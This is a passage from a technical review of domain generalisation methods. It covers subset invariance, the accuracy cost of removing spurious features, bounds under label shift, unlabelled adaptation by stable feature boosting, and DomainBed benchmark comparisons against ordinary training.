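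A feature that has the same p(z|y) in every possible domain will pass the invariance test however many training domains the developer adds. Adding domains does harm when it removes features that fail the test in some training domain but would have worked in the target. These include stable features whose strength varies, so that p(z|y) changes although p(y|z) does not, and features that predict the label in some domains, including the target, but are noise in others.

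Methods that don't look for a common core can keep improving as the number of domains grows. *Continuous Domain Generalization* (2025) models how a classifier's parameters vary from one domain to the next. On a synthetic two-class problem, the method's test error was below 10% with 20 training domains, below 5% with more than 50, and close to zero with 80. This approach requires the domains to vary in a pattern that the model can learn.

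### Invariance within subsets of domains

Nguyen and colleagues respond to the shrinkage by requiring features to be invariant only within subsets of domains. They illustrate the idea with four domains and two features. X₁ equals the label in the first two domains and is noise in the other two, and X₂ is the reverse. They argue that a representation with the same p(z|y) in all four domains must suppress at least one feature.

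That is too strong. If the noise has the same distribution in both cases, X₁ + X₂ is the label plus noise in every domain, so it passes the global test while using both features. If the noise is a coin flip between +1 and −1, a classifier based on the sum is 75% accurate, while one that is also given the pair of domains an example came from can be 100% accurate. But with coin-flip noise the inputs have the same distribution in all four domains, so the right feature to use can't be determined from the input, and 75% is the best possible accuracy without a domain label. Invariance within subsets therefore helps only if the subset can be identified from the input and the new domain resembles one of the subsets.

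Their method, MESSI, learns the subsets with a mixture of experts. A router assigns each input x a weight π_m(x) for each of six small networks, the experts, and the final features are the weighted average of the experts' outputs. A penalty brings together the features of the same class from domains i and j, separately for each expert m. Its strength is

σ(αρᵢ)·σ(αρⱼ),

where ρᵢ is the average weight that the router gives expert m for that class in domain i, and α is a constant. Other terms in the objective encourage the router to choose experts confidently and use all of them, and encourage the experts to differ.

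If σ is the usual logistic function, it is at least ½ for any non-negative input, so the strength is always between ¼ and 1. MESSI therefore only relaxes the global requirement, because each expert still aligns every pair of domains to some extent, including pairs it is hardly used for.

MESSI was the most accurate method on all four benchmarks when the methods used the same transformer, DeiT-S. GMoE is an earlier mixture of experts without MESSI's alignment.

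| Benchmark | ERM | GMoE | MESSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 86.2% | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| OfficeHome | 72.2% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
| TerraIncognita | 42.0% | 48.2% | 49.3% |
| DomainNet | 47.3% | 47.8% | 48.6% |
| Average | 61.9% | 64.2% | 66.2% |

GMoE alone achieved more than half of the gain over ERM. A comparison on PACS, with the architecture held fixed, gives a better idea of what alignment contributes:

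| Alignment | Accuracy on PACS |
|---|---|
| None | 89.1% |
| All pairs of domains | 87.1% |
| Random pairs | 87.0% |
| Pairs chosen by the router, without the terms for confident and balanced routing | 89.0% |
| Full method | 90.9% |

Aligning every pair lowered performance by 2 points, which supports the concern about global invariance. Choosing the pairs with the router avoided this loss but gave no gain by itself. Performance improved only with the routing terms, so it isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from subset invariance and how much from better use of the experts.

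Nguyen and colleagues tested the shrinkage more directly on digits that varied in rotation and colour. They increased the number of training domains while keeping the total number of training images fixed. They used CORAL, which penalises differences between the domains' feature means and covariances, as the comparison method.

| Method | Highest accuracy | Accuracy with the most domains | Drop |
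|---|---|---|---|
| CORAL, weakest penalty | 72.0% | 69.4% | 2.6 points |
| CORAL, strongest penalty | 67.7% | 59.8% | 7.9 points |
| MESSI | 75.3% | 73.5% | 1.9 points |

Accuracy first rose and then fell as domains were added. The drop grew steadily with the strength of the penalty, as expected from the shrinkage argument. But the total number of images was fixed, so adding domains also left fewer images in each, which could hurt any method. The comparison did not include ERM, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller drops comes from invariance. A quarter of the labels are random errors, so a classifier that uses only shape can reach about 75% accuracy, and MESSI came close to that.

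The method took about 12 times as long per training step as ERM on a ResNet-50. Using a faster measure of distance between feature distributions reduced this to about 4 times, but lowered average accuracy to 64.3%.

### Conditions for success with few domains

A developer with three or four domains will rarely satisfy any of the counting conditions. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) distinguish what such a developer must preserve from what would guarantee success, meaning a classifier that is optimal in every possible domain. They assume that the training domains include every value of the causal features that determine the label, and that each domain has unlimited data.

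The classifier must be optimal in every training domain, and its representation must retain all the information in the input about the invariant features. The representation may contain other information too. Vuong and colleagues prove that a suitable classifier exists on top of a representation if and only if the representation meets the second condition.

Optimality in the training domains becomes sufficient if one of the following also holds:

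- the representation is exactly invariant;
- the training domains cover every combination of causal and spurious features;
- the classifier remains optimal under every transformation of the inputs that preserves the invariant features.

Nobody can verify these extra conditions from a few domains. Methods designed to meet them can still help by ruling out some bad classifiers, but they may also rule out all the good ones.

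A good classifier still exists if a projection leaves a spurious direction in place, although training may not find it. But if the projection removes information about a stable feature that the remaining directions do not duplicate, no classifier that uses its output can be optimal. With few domains, this is a reason to remove too little rather than too much.

An experiment on PACS shows the effect of removing too much. Vuong and colleagues added an information bottleneck, a penalty on how much the features reveal about the input, and increased its strength:

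| Penalty strength | Photographs | Sketches | Average of four domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 82.6% | 88.1% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 78.5% | 86.5% |
| 100 | 97.5% | 44.1% | 75.8% |

Each column gives accuracy when that domain was left out of training. A network pushed hard to discard information could apparently keep cues that worked in its training domains and in photographs, but lose those needed for sketches. In-domain accuracy would be a poor way to detect this loss, because the discarded information was redundant in training.

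Vuong and colleagues' own method, subspace representation alignment, groups inputs by the classifier's predicted label probabilities and aligns domains only within each group. ("Subspace" here means a group of inputs, not a set of directions.) This avoids forcing together domains with different label proportions. The method averaged 64.6% on five benchmarks, compared with 63.3% for ERM and 62.0% to 62.6% for two methods that align whole domains or classes. Combined with SWAD's weight averaging, it reached 67.9%, against 66.9% for SWAD alone. The paper's results table contradicts its claim that the method beats every baseline on every dataset. Without SWAD, for example, it scored 66.4% on OfficeHome, compared with 70.9% for a version of invariant risk minimisation with an information bottleneck.

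The framework also excludes some important cases, because it assumes that the causal features contain all the information the input has about the label. The two-feature example is one such case, since z₂ improves predictions even when z₁ is known. As the first section showed, no single classifier is optimal in both training domains, so the first necessary condition cannot be met. The classifier based on z₁ is still the sensible choice for a domain where the shortcut may reverse. A classifier can therefore be reliable in every domain without meeting the two conditions, which are necessary only for optimality in every domain.

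### Guarantees for small samples

Most of these results assume unlimited data in each domain. Zheng (2026), in *Can Domain Generalization be Guaranteed in Small-Sample Learning?*, considers E domains with only N examples each, and a model trained with a penalty λ on its squared size. The paper bounds the difference between the average loss in the target domains and the training loss by

(2σ²κ²/(λEN) + β*)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2EN)) + 2√2·M·d̄,

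with probability at least 1 − δ. Here σ and κ limit how sharply the loss and the model can vary, M is the largest possible loss, and β* measures how much the loss of the most stable available model changes when one domain is replaced. The last term contains d̄, the average Jensen–Shannon distance between training and target domains, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to about 0.83.

Regularisation affects only the first part. When d̄ is above about 0.35, the last term alone exceeds M, so the bound allows any loss. In the two-feature example, the new domain is about 0.58 from the first training domain and further from the second. The bound therefore doesn't limit the loss in the situation that motivates removing a shortcut.

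The target loss can be high even when it is close to the training loss. A very large λ, for example, pushes the model towards a constant output, which has a similar loss in every domain but ignores the input. Zheng acknowledges that the theory gives no method for choosing λ.

The first part of the bound also appears to rest on a mistake. If a fixed classifier is wrong half the time and is tested on one example from each of 100 domains, replacing one domain changes its measured error rate by at most 0.01. Zheng's second theorem then implies that the measured error rate exceeds about 50.12% in at most 5% of samples. In fact, it is 51% or higher in about 46% of samples. The proof rescales the deviation on one side of an inequality but not on the other, which makes the sampling term too small by a factor of EN.

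Other work also supports the general idea that simpler models can generalise better across domains. In *Finding lost DG*, Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022) bound the error in unseen domains using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random labels. They suggest that domain generalisation methods differ mostly in how they trade training error against complexity. They recommend ordinary training with regularisation, choosing its strength by holding out each training domain in turn and testing on it. This is a practical way to choose λ, but a held-out domain is informative only if it differs from the others in the way the target will.

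## What does the restriction cost in accuracy?

Developers should expect in-domain accuracy to fall even if they have enough domains and remove exactly the right direction, because a spurious direction predicts the label in the training domains, including on fresh data from them. In the first section's two-feature example, removing z₂ lowered accuracy by 8 points in one training domain and 14 in the other. In return, the model is protected against a new domain where the correlation is weaker or reversed.

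Other accuracy losses bring no benefit. Earlier sections covered three causes: removing too many directions, which adds a term to GRIT's risk bound; erasing label information along with an attribute, which SPLICE tries to limit; and having fewer invariant features as domains are added. A restriction can also reduce accuracy because the training set is small, the task needs the shortcut, or label frequencies differ between domains.

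### The break-even point

As the first section showed, the accuracy of the ERM score z₁ + 1.2z₂ is the normal cumulative probability at (1 + 1.2a)/1.562, and that of z₁ alone is the normal cumulative probability at 1. The two are equal when 1 + 1.2a = 1.562, or a ≈ 0.47, so removing z₂ improves accuracy in the new domain only if a is below that value there. Removal can help even if the correlation doesn't reverse, but the correlation must fall to less than half of what it was in the weaker training domain.

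| Strength a in the new domain | ERM | Stable feature only | Best classifier for that domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| 0 | 74% | 84% | 84% |
| 0.47 | 84% | 84% | 87% |
| 1 | 92% | 84% | 92% |
| 2 | 98.5% | 84% | 98.7% |

The last column uses the score z₁ + a·z₂, which requires knowing a in the new domain. A reversed feature is as informative as the original to a classifier that accounts for the reversal. Discarding z₂ therefore gives lower accuracy than using this score, unless a = 0.

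The break-even point rises with the classifier's reliance on the shortcut. If the weight on z₂ is r times the weight on z₁ under ERM, the two classifiers are equally accurate at a = (√(1 + r²) − 1)/r. The break-even point is 0.24 for r = 0.5 and 0.72 for r = 3.

A developer who does not know a can still decide by estimating the probability p that the correlation reverses to a = −1. Assume that if it does not reverse, the new domain is equally likely to resemble either training domain. Removing the feature gains 39 points of accuracy if the correlation reverses and loses 11 on average if it does not, so removal gives higher expected accuracy when p is above 22%. A developer who cares mainly about the worst case would remove the feature at a lower p.

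Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, measured a similar crossover on ColoredMNIST. They tested ERM and invariant risk minimisation at many levels of agreement:

| Images where colour agrees with the label | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 88.5% | 70.3% |
| 80% | 79.7% | 70.4% |
| 70% | 70.6% | 70.2% |
| 60% | 61.4% | 69.9% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 69.9% |

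ERM's accuracy roughly equals the agreement between colour and label, so ERM and the classifier that relies on shape are equally accurate when agreement is about 70%, which is the shape classifier's accuracy. At the training domains' agreement levels of 90% and 80%, the shape classifier is 18 and 9 points less accurate than ERM, respectively.

### Gaps in a small training set

In the two-feature example, z₂ adds information about the label that z₁ lacks. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that removing a feature can reduce accuracy even when the remaining features determine the label exactly, if the model has more parameters than training examples.

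The analysis covers linear regression without noise. The core features z determine both the target, y = θ\*·z, and the spurious feature, s = β\*·z. Deleting s loses no information because z remains. Many weight vectors fit the training data perfectly, and the analysis assumes that training finds the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent tends to do in such problems.

The smallest example has two core features, z₁ and z₂, with y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂. The only training point is z = (1, 0), so s = 1 and y = 2.

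- Without s, the smallest weights that fit are (2, 0), and the model predicts 2z₁.
- With s, the model can share the work. Putting weight 1 on z₁ and weight 1 on s also gives 2, and the sum of the squared weights is 2 instead of 4. The prediction is z₁ + s, which equals 2z₁ + αz₂.

The training data contain no information about z₂. The first model therefore gives it a weight of 0, while the second implicitly gives it a weight of α. The true weight is 2, so removing s increases the error when α is between 0 and 4 and reduces it when α is outside that range.

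A third core feature can make the effect differ between groups. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and let the training example be z = (1, 0, 0). The model with s then predicts 2z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, which is right about z₂ and wrong about z₃, whereas the model without s ignores both. If z₂ and z₃ are uncorrelated with mean zero, removal helps a group only if its variance along z₂ is less than three times its variance along z₃. (The inequality in the paper has the factor of three on the wrong side, but the general result that Khani and Liang prove gives this condition.)

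In general, the model that uses s makes the same predictions as one with core weights

Πθ\* + w(I − Π)β\*, where w = β\*·Πθ\* / (1 + β\*·Πβ\*).

Here Π projects onto the directions that the training examples span. The model without s has weights Πθ\*, so including s only adds a guess about directions absent from the training data. The guess is good if s and y relate to each other in those directions much as they do in the training data. Khani and Liang show that removing s can raise or lower the error even when the dataset is balanced so that s and y are independent, because the effect also depends on the distribution of z.

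Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. If two spurious features both equal 1 in the single training example, the smallest solution gives each a weight of 2/3. Deleting one raises the other's weight to 1. In GRIT's results on UrbanCars, removing the background likewise made the classifier more vulnerable to the second object.

The experiments used small labelled training sets of 1,000 images or 500 comments. One task was to tell whether a celebrity in a CelebA photograph wears lipstick, and the spurious feature was the label for earrings.

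| Test images | Share of images | With the earring label | Without it | Without it, after self-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% | 83.4% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% | 58.7% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% | 84.8% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% | 85.2% |
| All | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 83.2% |

Average accuracy fell by one point, but accuracy in the worst group rose by 26. This is a very good trade for someone worried about a shift in which earrings and lipstick are no longer correlated. The photographs still show the earrings, so the experiment measures only the effect of deleting an explicit input. A projection that also removed the visual evidence might lower accuracy more.

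In a test of toxic-comment detection, replacing identity terms such as "gay" with a neutral token lowered average accuracy from 90.1% to 89.0%. For comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on harmless ones. Part of this loss may not be real, because Khani and Liang found biased labels in the data, including a comment labelled toxic for calling a user gay.

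The last column of the table shows a remedy that needs unlabelled data. One model is trained with the spurious feature and labels the unlabelled examples. A second model is then trained without that feature, on both the true labels and these predicted ones. In the linear theory, the second model reproduces the first model's predictions exactly, including any errors about unseen directions. It therefore protects against changes in s itself but not against a false assumption about how s relates to the label. More labelled data is a simpler solution. On pairs of handwritten digits, where the second digit was the shortcut, the gap between the models with and without the shortcut shrank as the training set grew.

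### Shortcuts that the task needs

If a task requires the removed feature, more data cannot recover the lost accuracy. In natural language inference, the word "not" is a well-known shortcut for predicting contradictions, but some examples can't be solved without it. "The differential will not grow" contradicts a sentence saying that the differential adds up to a large sum, and no one could identify the contradiction with "not" blanked out.

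Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe spurious features with two quantities. A feature's *probability of necessity* is the chance that changing it would change the label. Its *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding it to an example with a different label would produce the given label. In a film review, the director's name is low on both, since adding or changing it doesn't affect the sentiment. Negation has high necessity and low sufficiency. They call both features spurious because neither is sufficient, but a good model should ignore only the name.

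To test the effect of removal, they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large and applied iterative nullspace projection to its features. The target was lexical overlap (the share of words that two sentences have in common) in one training set and a pair of exclamation marks, which they had added to some examples, in the other. They had balanced both sets so that the target was independent of the label.

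Removing the exclamation marks had no significant effect on task accuracy. Removing lexical overlap took about 300 rounds, and accuracy on the most affected group fell sharply at about the point where a probe could no longer detect the overlap. Overlap alone did not predict the label in the balanced data, so accuracy probably fell because the model used overlap in combination with other features. For example, "The actor paid the doctor" follows from "The doctor was paid by the actor", but changing one of the shared words usually makes the inference invalid.

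The size of the drop is less certain. Kumar and colleagues showed that nullspace projection can delete task features even when they are separate from the attribute, and each of the 300 rounds is another chance for this to happen. The exclamation marks are only a partial control, because the network may store such a simple feature in far fewer directions.

A synthetic task from the same paper isolates the problem. The label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions is true: the first two symbols in a sequence are identical (A), or the symbol 2 appears somewhere in it (B). A and B together determine the label, but if they are independent and each is true half the time, neither predicts it alone. Deleting B from the features therefore reduces a classifier to chance accuracy.

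Tests that examine one direction at a time fail on the same task. Suppose that among cases where B is true, A is true in 10% of them in one domain and 40% in another. The label is then 1 in 90% of those cases in the first domain and 60% in the second. B's relation to the label changes between domains, so B is a spurious direction by the first section's definition, even though A and B together have exactly the same relation to the label in both domains. A method can detect this only by testing the retained features jointly.

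Detecting an attribute with a probe is weak evidence that the model misuses it. Joshi and colleagues measured how compactly a probe could encode lexical overlap, and found that overlap was at least as easy to extract from the features after three kinds of debiasing as after ordinary training. They argue that a model trained on balanced data still needs overlap as part of more complex features.

A low score on a hard test set does not prove that a model misuses a feature. RoBERTa-large was right on only 56.2% of the non-entailment examples in HANS, a test set built to expose reliance on word overlap, but on 93.6% of high-overlap, non-entailment examples from MultiNLI. HANS also contains grammatical constructions that are rare in the training data, and erasing overlap information from a model's features would not teach it to understand them.

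### Matching features when label frequencies differ

The first section described how requiring equal p(z) fails when two domains have different shares of positive labels. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, turned this into a lower bound on error. For two domains S and T, a shared feature extractor and a shared classifier, the error rates satisfy

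ε_S + ε_T ≥ ½[d(Y_S, Y_T) − d(Z_S, Z_T)]²,

provided that the difference in brackets is not negative. Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance with logarithms to base 2, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1. The first distance compares the domains' label frequencies and the second compares their features.

The proof uses the triangle inequality. The predictions are a function of the features, so the distance between the two domains' prediction distributions is at most the distance between their feature distributions. Within each domain, the distance between the predicted and true label frequencies is at most the square root of the error rate. The distance between the two domains' true label frequencies is therefore at most d(Z_S, Z_T) + √ε_S + √ε_T, and rearranging gives the bound.

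If 50% of the labels are positive in one domain and 90% in the other, the label distance is 0.38. With perfectly matched features, the bound implies that the two error rates add up to at least 7%. A direct argument gives a much higher minimum. A classifier using matched features predicts positive for the same share q of examples in both domains, so its error is at least |q − 0.5| in the first and |q − 0.9| in the second, and the sum is at least 40%.

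Equal label frequencies do not guarantee success either. In a counterexample from the same paper, inputs are uniform between −1 and 0 in the source domain and between 1 and 2 in the target. The label is positive between −½ and 1½, so a single rule is perfect in both domains. Shifting both sets of inputs onto the interval from 0 to 1 makes their distributions match exactly, but it puts the positives in the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target. Any classifier is then right about each point in one domain and wrong in the other, so the two error rates always add up to 100%, even though equal label frequencies make the lower bound zero.

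Zhao and colleagues also trained digit classifiers with an adversarial method that aligns the features of two datasets. In four transfers between MNIST, USPS and SVHN, accuracy on the target rose in the first few iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. They attribute the decline to differences in label frequencies. The curves fit that explanation, but the decline could also come from the problem in the counterexample, with the alignment matching one digit in the source to a different digit in the target.

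A later paper, *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020), calls algorithms that combine matched features with a low source error "fundamentally flawed" when label distributions differ. That criticism applies to methods that match p(z), but not to every projection. In the two-feature example, deleting only z₂ leaves z₁, whose distribution still varies between domains with different label frequencies, so the bound does not force the error up. In domain generalisation, the developer can match only the training domains, so the bound limits how well the classifier can do in any two of them.

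### Label information and training loss

Some methods go further and match the joint distribution p(z, y) across domains. Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Classifier for Domain Generalization*, give a lower bound on what this costs in training. Let I(Xᵢ; Y) be the information that the inputs carry about the label in domain i, and let I_min be the smallest such value among the M training domains. According to their theorem, matching raises the lowest achievable total cross-entropy loss by at least

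Σᵢ [I(Xᵢ; Y) − I_min].

Features that have the same joint distribution with the label in every domain must be equally informative about it in every domain, so they can be no more informative than the inputs in the hardest domain. If clear photographs determine a two-valued label completely (1 bit) and faint sketches carry only 0.6 bits about it, these features carry at most 0.6 bits in both domains. The loss on photographs then rises by at least 0.4 bits.

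The theorem holds only if a single classifier can make the best use of the inputs in every domain, an assumption the paper does not state. Suppose the input is a single coin flip that equals the label in the first domain and is its opposite 90% of the time in the second. According to the formula, ignoring the coin raises the total loss by 0.47 bits. For a single classifier, the increase is only 0.014 bits, because the coin matches the label in 55% of the pooled data and so provides almost no help. The theorem therefore overstates the loss in accuracy in the same situation that motivates removing a shortcut. The assumption is more reasonable for photographs and sketches, where the network can usually identify which domain an image comes from.

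Matching the joint distribution also reduces accuracy, because it is a stricter condition than keeping p(y|z) the same across domains. A method that tests only p(y|z) can keep a stable feature that is clearer in photographs than in sketches.

A second theorem shows that if a network reduces intermediate features Q to invariant features Z, the lowest possible loss in the new domain rises by at least the label information that Q contains and Z lacks. The theorem compares the best classifiers for the new domain rather than the ones that training would find. In the two-feature example with a = −1, the best classifier on both features is 92% accurate and the best on z₁ alone is 84%, as the theorem would suggest. But a classifier trained with ERM on both features is only 45% accurate.

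Long and colleagues conclude that a classifier should accommodate domain-specific features. They replace the linear head with a mixture of Gaussians for each class, so that photographed dogs and sketched dogs can form separate clusters. To discourage shortcuts, they shuffle the less active feature units between images of the same class, because they assume those units are the most likely to carry spurious correlations. RSC, which mutes the features with the largest gradients, rests on nearly the opposite assumption.

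With a ResNet-18, the method reached 64.5% on OfficeHome, compared with 60.5% for ERM and 64.0% for the best competing method. It beat the best competitor by 0.2 points on PACS and 0.4 on TerraIncognita. On the PACS photographs, it had the lowest accuracy of the 14 methods listed. Its in-domain accuracy averaged 84.0% over five benchmarks, compared with 82.4% to 83.3% for three alternatives, which is consistent with it keeping more label information. That in-domain comparison left out ERM, so it doesn't show whether the method avoids the usual in-domain loss.

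### Refitting the unstable features without labels

A mixture model fitted to the training domains still relies on an assumption about how unstable features will relate to the label in a new domain. Stable feature boosting, a method from Eastwood and colleagues, learns this relationship from unlabelled data in the new domain. It keeps the stable and unstable features separate, and uses predictions from the stable ones to train a new classifier on the unstable ones.

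For a label with values 0 and 1, the procedure is:

1. Apply the stable classifier to unlabelled examples from the new domain. Its predicted probabilities serve as pseudo-labels Ŷ.
2. Train a classifier to predict Ŷ from the unstable features X_U alone.
3. Correct this classifier for the errors in the pseudo-labels, using

   Pr(Y = 1 | X_U) = [Pr(Ŷ = 1 | X_U) + ε₀ − 1] / (ε₀ + ε₁ − 1),

   where ε₀ and ε₁ are the accuracies of the pseudo-labels on the two classes.
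4. Add the log-odds from the stable and unstable classifiers, and subtract the log-odds of a positive label overall.

The second step leaves out the stable features because a classifier that had them could reproduce the pseudo-labels perfectly and would learn nothing about the unstable features. Calculating the accuracies in the third step doesn't require true labels either. If the stable classifier's probabilities are accurate, ε₁ is the average squared probability divided by the average probability, and a similar formula gives ε₀.

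In the two-feature example with a = −1, the stable feature z₁ gives a positive label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2z₁)), and pseudo-labels drawn with these probabilities are correct 77.5% of the time in both classes. When z₂ = 1, the true probability of a positive label is 12%, but a classifier trained on the pseudo-labels would estimate 29%. The correction recovers the 12%, since (0.29 + 0.775 − 1)/0.55 ≈ 0.12. Adding the log-odds from the two features gives the score z₁ − z₂, which is 92% accurate. This is the best possible accuracy in this domain and 8 points higher than when z₂ is discarded.

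Eastwood and colleagues prove that the method converges to the best classifier for the new domain, given enough unlabelled data, under three main conditions:

- the stable features have the same p(y|z) in the new domain as in training;
- they carry at least some information about the label there;
- the stable and unstable features are independent of each other once the label is known.

In principle, a stable classifier that is barely better than chance satisfies the second condition. But ε₀ + ε₁ − 1 is then close to zero, and the correction amplifies sampling errors.

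The third condition is more restrictive. Suppose X_S and X_U are independent coin flips with values 0 and 1. The label could be X_S·X_U or X_S·(1 − X_U). X_S predicts the label equally well in both cases, so pseudo-labels from X_S cannot distinguish the two rules. Features that must be used in combination, such as negation, tend to violate this condition. The first condition can also fail. If the new domain has a different share of positives, the log-odds given a stable feature such as z₁ shift, as the first section showed, which introduces error into the pseudo-labels.

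### What adaptation recovers

On ColoredMNIST, the method recovered most of the accuracy lost by ignoring colour. The table compares the method with invariant risk minimisation, and with ERM and invariant risk minimisation when each retrains the whole network on its own predictions in the new domain.

| Images where colour agrees with the label | Invariant risk minimisation | ERM, retrained on its own predictions | Invariant risk minimisation, retrained likewise | Stable feature boosting |
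|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 89.4% | 90.5% |
| 70% | 70.2% | 70.1% | 68.7% | 71.0% |
| 50% | 69.9% | 50.1% | 63.5% | 69.2% |
| 30% | 69.7% | 30.1% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 10% | 69.6% | 9.9% | 87.2% | 88.7% |

ERM's predictions mostly follow colour, so retraining on them reinforces its reliance on colour. Starting from a stable classifier avoids this, and even simple retraining then recovers most of the benefit when colour is informative. When colour is uninformative, simple retraining loses 6 points, while stable feature boosting loses less than 1.

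In the standard test domain, where colour agrees with 10% of labels, stable feature boosting without adaptation scored 70.6%. Training on uncorrected pseudo-labels raised this to 78.0%, and correcting their bias raised it to 83.4%. Calibrating the stable classifier and repeating the procedure five times raised it to 88.7%, close to the 89.0% from adapting with true labels. Eastwood and colleagues chose the training settings using labelled data from the test domain, as is common on this dataset, but chose the adaptation settings using only the training domains.

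The gains on real images were smaller. In each of the four PACS domains, adaptation added between 2.1 and 2.9 points of accuracy and the adapted classifier beat ERM, by 1.1 points on art and 6.4 on sketches. Nobody knows whether the independence condition holds on PACS. On synthetic data that violated the condition, the method still raised accuracy to 88.6%, compared with 69.6% for invariant risk minimisation.

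On Camelyon17, where the task is to detect tumours in tissue images from different hospitals, adaptation made almost no difference. ERM and invariant risk minimisation both scored 90.2%, and stable feature boosting scored 89.8% before adaptation and 90.3% after it. A lower learning rate and early stopping had raised ERM from about 70% to about 90%, a far larger gain than any treatment of unstable features achieved. If a stable classifier does no better than ERM in the new domain, there is little reason to expect building on it to help.

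Adaptation also changes the task from domain generalisation to domain adaptation, because it needs a batch of inputs from the new domain before it can improve on the stable classifier. A hospital could collect unlabelled scans for a few weeks, but a system that must be right about its first patient could use only the stable features.

Later work relaxes some of these requirements. Nguyen, Wang and colleagues argue in *Adapting to Shifting Correlations with Unlabeled Data Calibration* (2024) that earlier adaptation methods make unrealistic assumptions or cannot handle several confounders at once. Their method uses unlabelled samples from a new site to infer how the label and the confounders interact there, then adjusts the model's predictions accordingly. They report that it outperforms competing methods on real and synthetic data. *Unifying Invariant and Variant Features for Graph Out-of-Distribution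 via Probability of Necessity and Sufficiency* (2024) applies the same sequence of pseudo-labelling, correction and combination to networks that classify graphs.

*Invariant Subspace Decomposition* (2024) treats points in time as the domains. For linear prediction problems, it splits the relationship between inputs and target into a constant part and a changing part by looking for axes that approximately diagonalise several matrices at once. With no data from the period of interest, the method predicts from the constant part alone. Once a small amount of recent training data is available, the method can use it to estimate the changing part and add that back.

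## Does it beat ordinary training on benchmarks?

A restriction that lowers in-domain accuracy must raise accuracy in unseen domains enough to make up for the loss. Most of the methods described so far come from papers that report higher accuracy than ERM in unseen domains. But a new method can look better just because its developers tuned it more carefully than the baseline or gave it a larger network. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried to remove these differences in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) by testing nine algorithms under the same conditions.

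### DomainBed

The test suite, DomainBed, has seven image datasets. In PACS, VLCS, OfficeHome, TerraIncognita and DomainNet, the domains are different image styles or sources. The other two, ColoredMNIST and a set of rotated digits, are synthetic. The algorithms tested were ERM, invariant risk minimisation, GroupDRO, four methods that match feature distributions across domains (including CORAL and MMD), one that trains on blends of images from different domains, and one based on meta-learning.

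Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out each domain in turn and tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which meant training 45,900 networks. They also argued that a method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose its settings, and compared three rules:

- *Training-domain validation* picks the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the training domains.
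- *Leave-one-domain-out* trains without each training domain in turn, tests on it, and picks the setting with the highest average.
- *Oracle selection* uses data from the test domain. They limited it to one query per setting and did not consider it a valid way to benchmark.

| Selection rule | ERM | Invariant risk minimisation | Best of the other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% (CORAL) |
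| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 64.7% (MMD) |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.4% (MMD) |

Under every rule, no method beat ERM's average by more than one point. On the four datasets where the paper compared ERM with the best published results, ERM was ahead by 0.8 to 2 points. The paper attributes this to a larger network, careful tuning and strong data augmentation, and notes that competing methods might improve with the same techniques.

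The augmentation complicates the comparison because it gave DomainBed's ERM some invariance, chosen by hand rather than by comparing domains. Except on the digits, DomainBed randomly altered the colours of the training images and turned a tenth of them grey, which discourages a network from relying on colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe augmentation as a form of feature removal.

ColoredMNIST is the only dataset where the shortcut reverses, and the selection rule mattered more than the algorithm on it. With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms scored between 51.5% and 52.0%. With oracle selection, invariant risk minimisation reached 70.2% and ERM 58.5%. When colour predicts the label in the validation data, choosing settings by validation accuracy can favour the reliance on colour that the method is meant to prevent. Invariant risk minimisation's overall lead over ERM under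 oracle selection comes entirely from this dataset. On the other six, invariant risk minimisation averages 69.0% and ERM 70.7%.

### What the later gains come from

Recent papers report larger gains. The margin over ERM, averaged over the five datasets without digits, is 1.3 points for subspace representation alignment (2025), 2.4 for the search for aligned gradients (2025), 3.2 for JPS with a ResNet-50 (2025) and 3.4 for DSP-Reg (2026). If these results are taken at face value, DomainBed's finding no longer holds.

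But SWAD's weight averaging, which does not use differences between domains, raised ERM from 63.3% to 66.9% on the same five datasets, a gain of 3.6 points and more than any of those four. Adding either the nuclear norm penalty or subspace representation alignment to SWAD gained about one more point. This is probably the better estimate of what such methods add to a strong baseline, and it is close to what DomainBed found in 2020.

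Pretraining has made a bigger difference than restricting the features. In Pan and colleagues' results for JPS, replacing a ResNet-50 with a CLIP transformer raised ERM from 64.2% to 72.2%, and JPS raised it further to 76.4%. About two thirds of the total improvement therefore came with the new backbone, although the two networks differ in architecture as well as in pretraining.

In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) measured the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of each test image and its embedding of a caption naming the correct class. They then fine-tuned the network on the training domains and grouped the test images by this similarity score. Accuracy was close to zero for some low-scoring images and nearly perfect for high-scoring ones. Whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking image was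 a much weaker predictor of accuracy.

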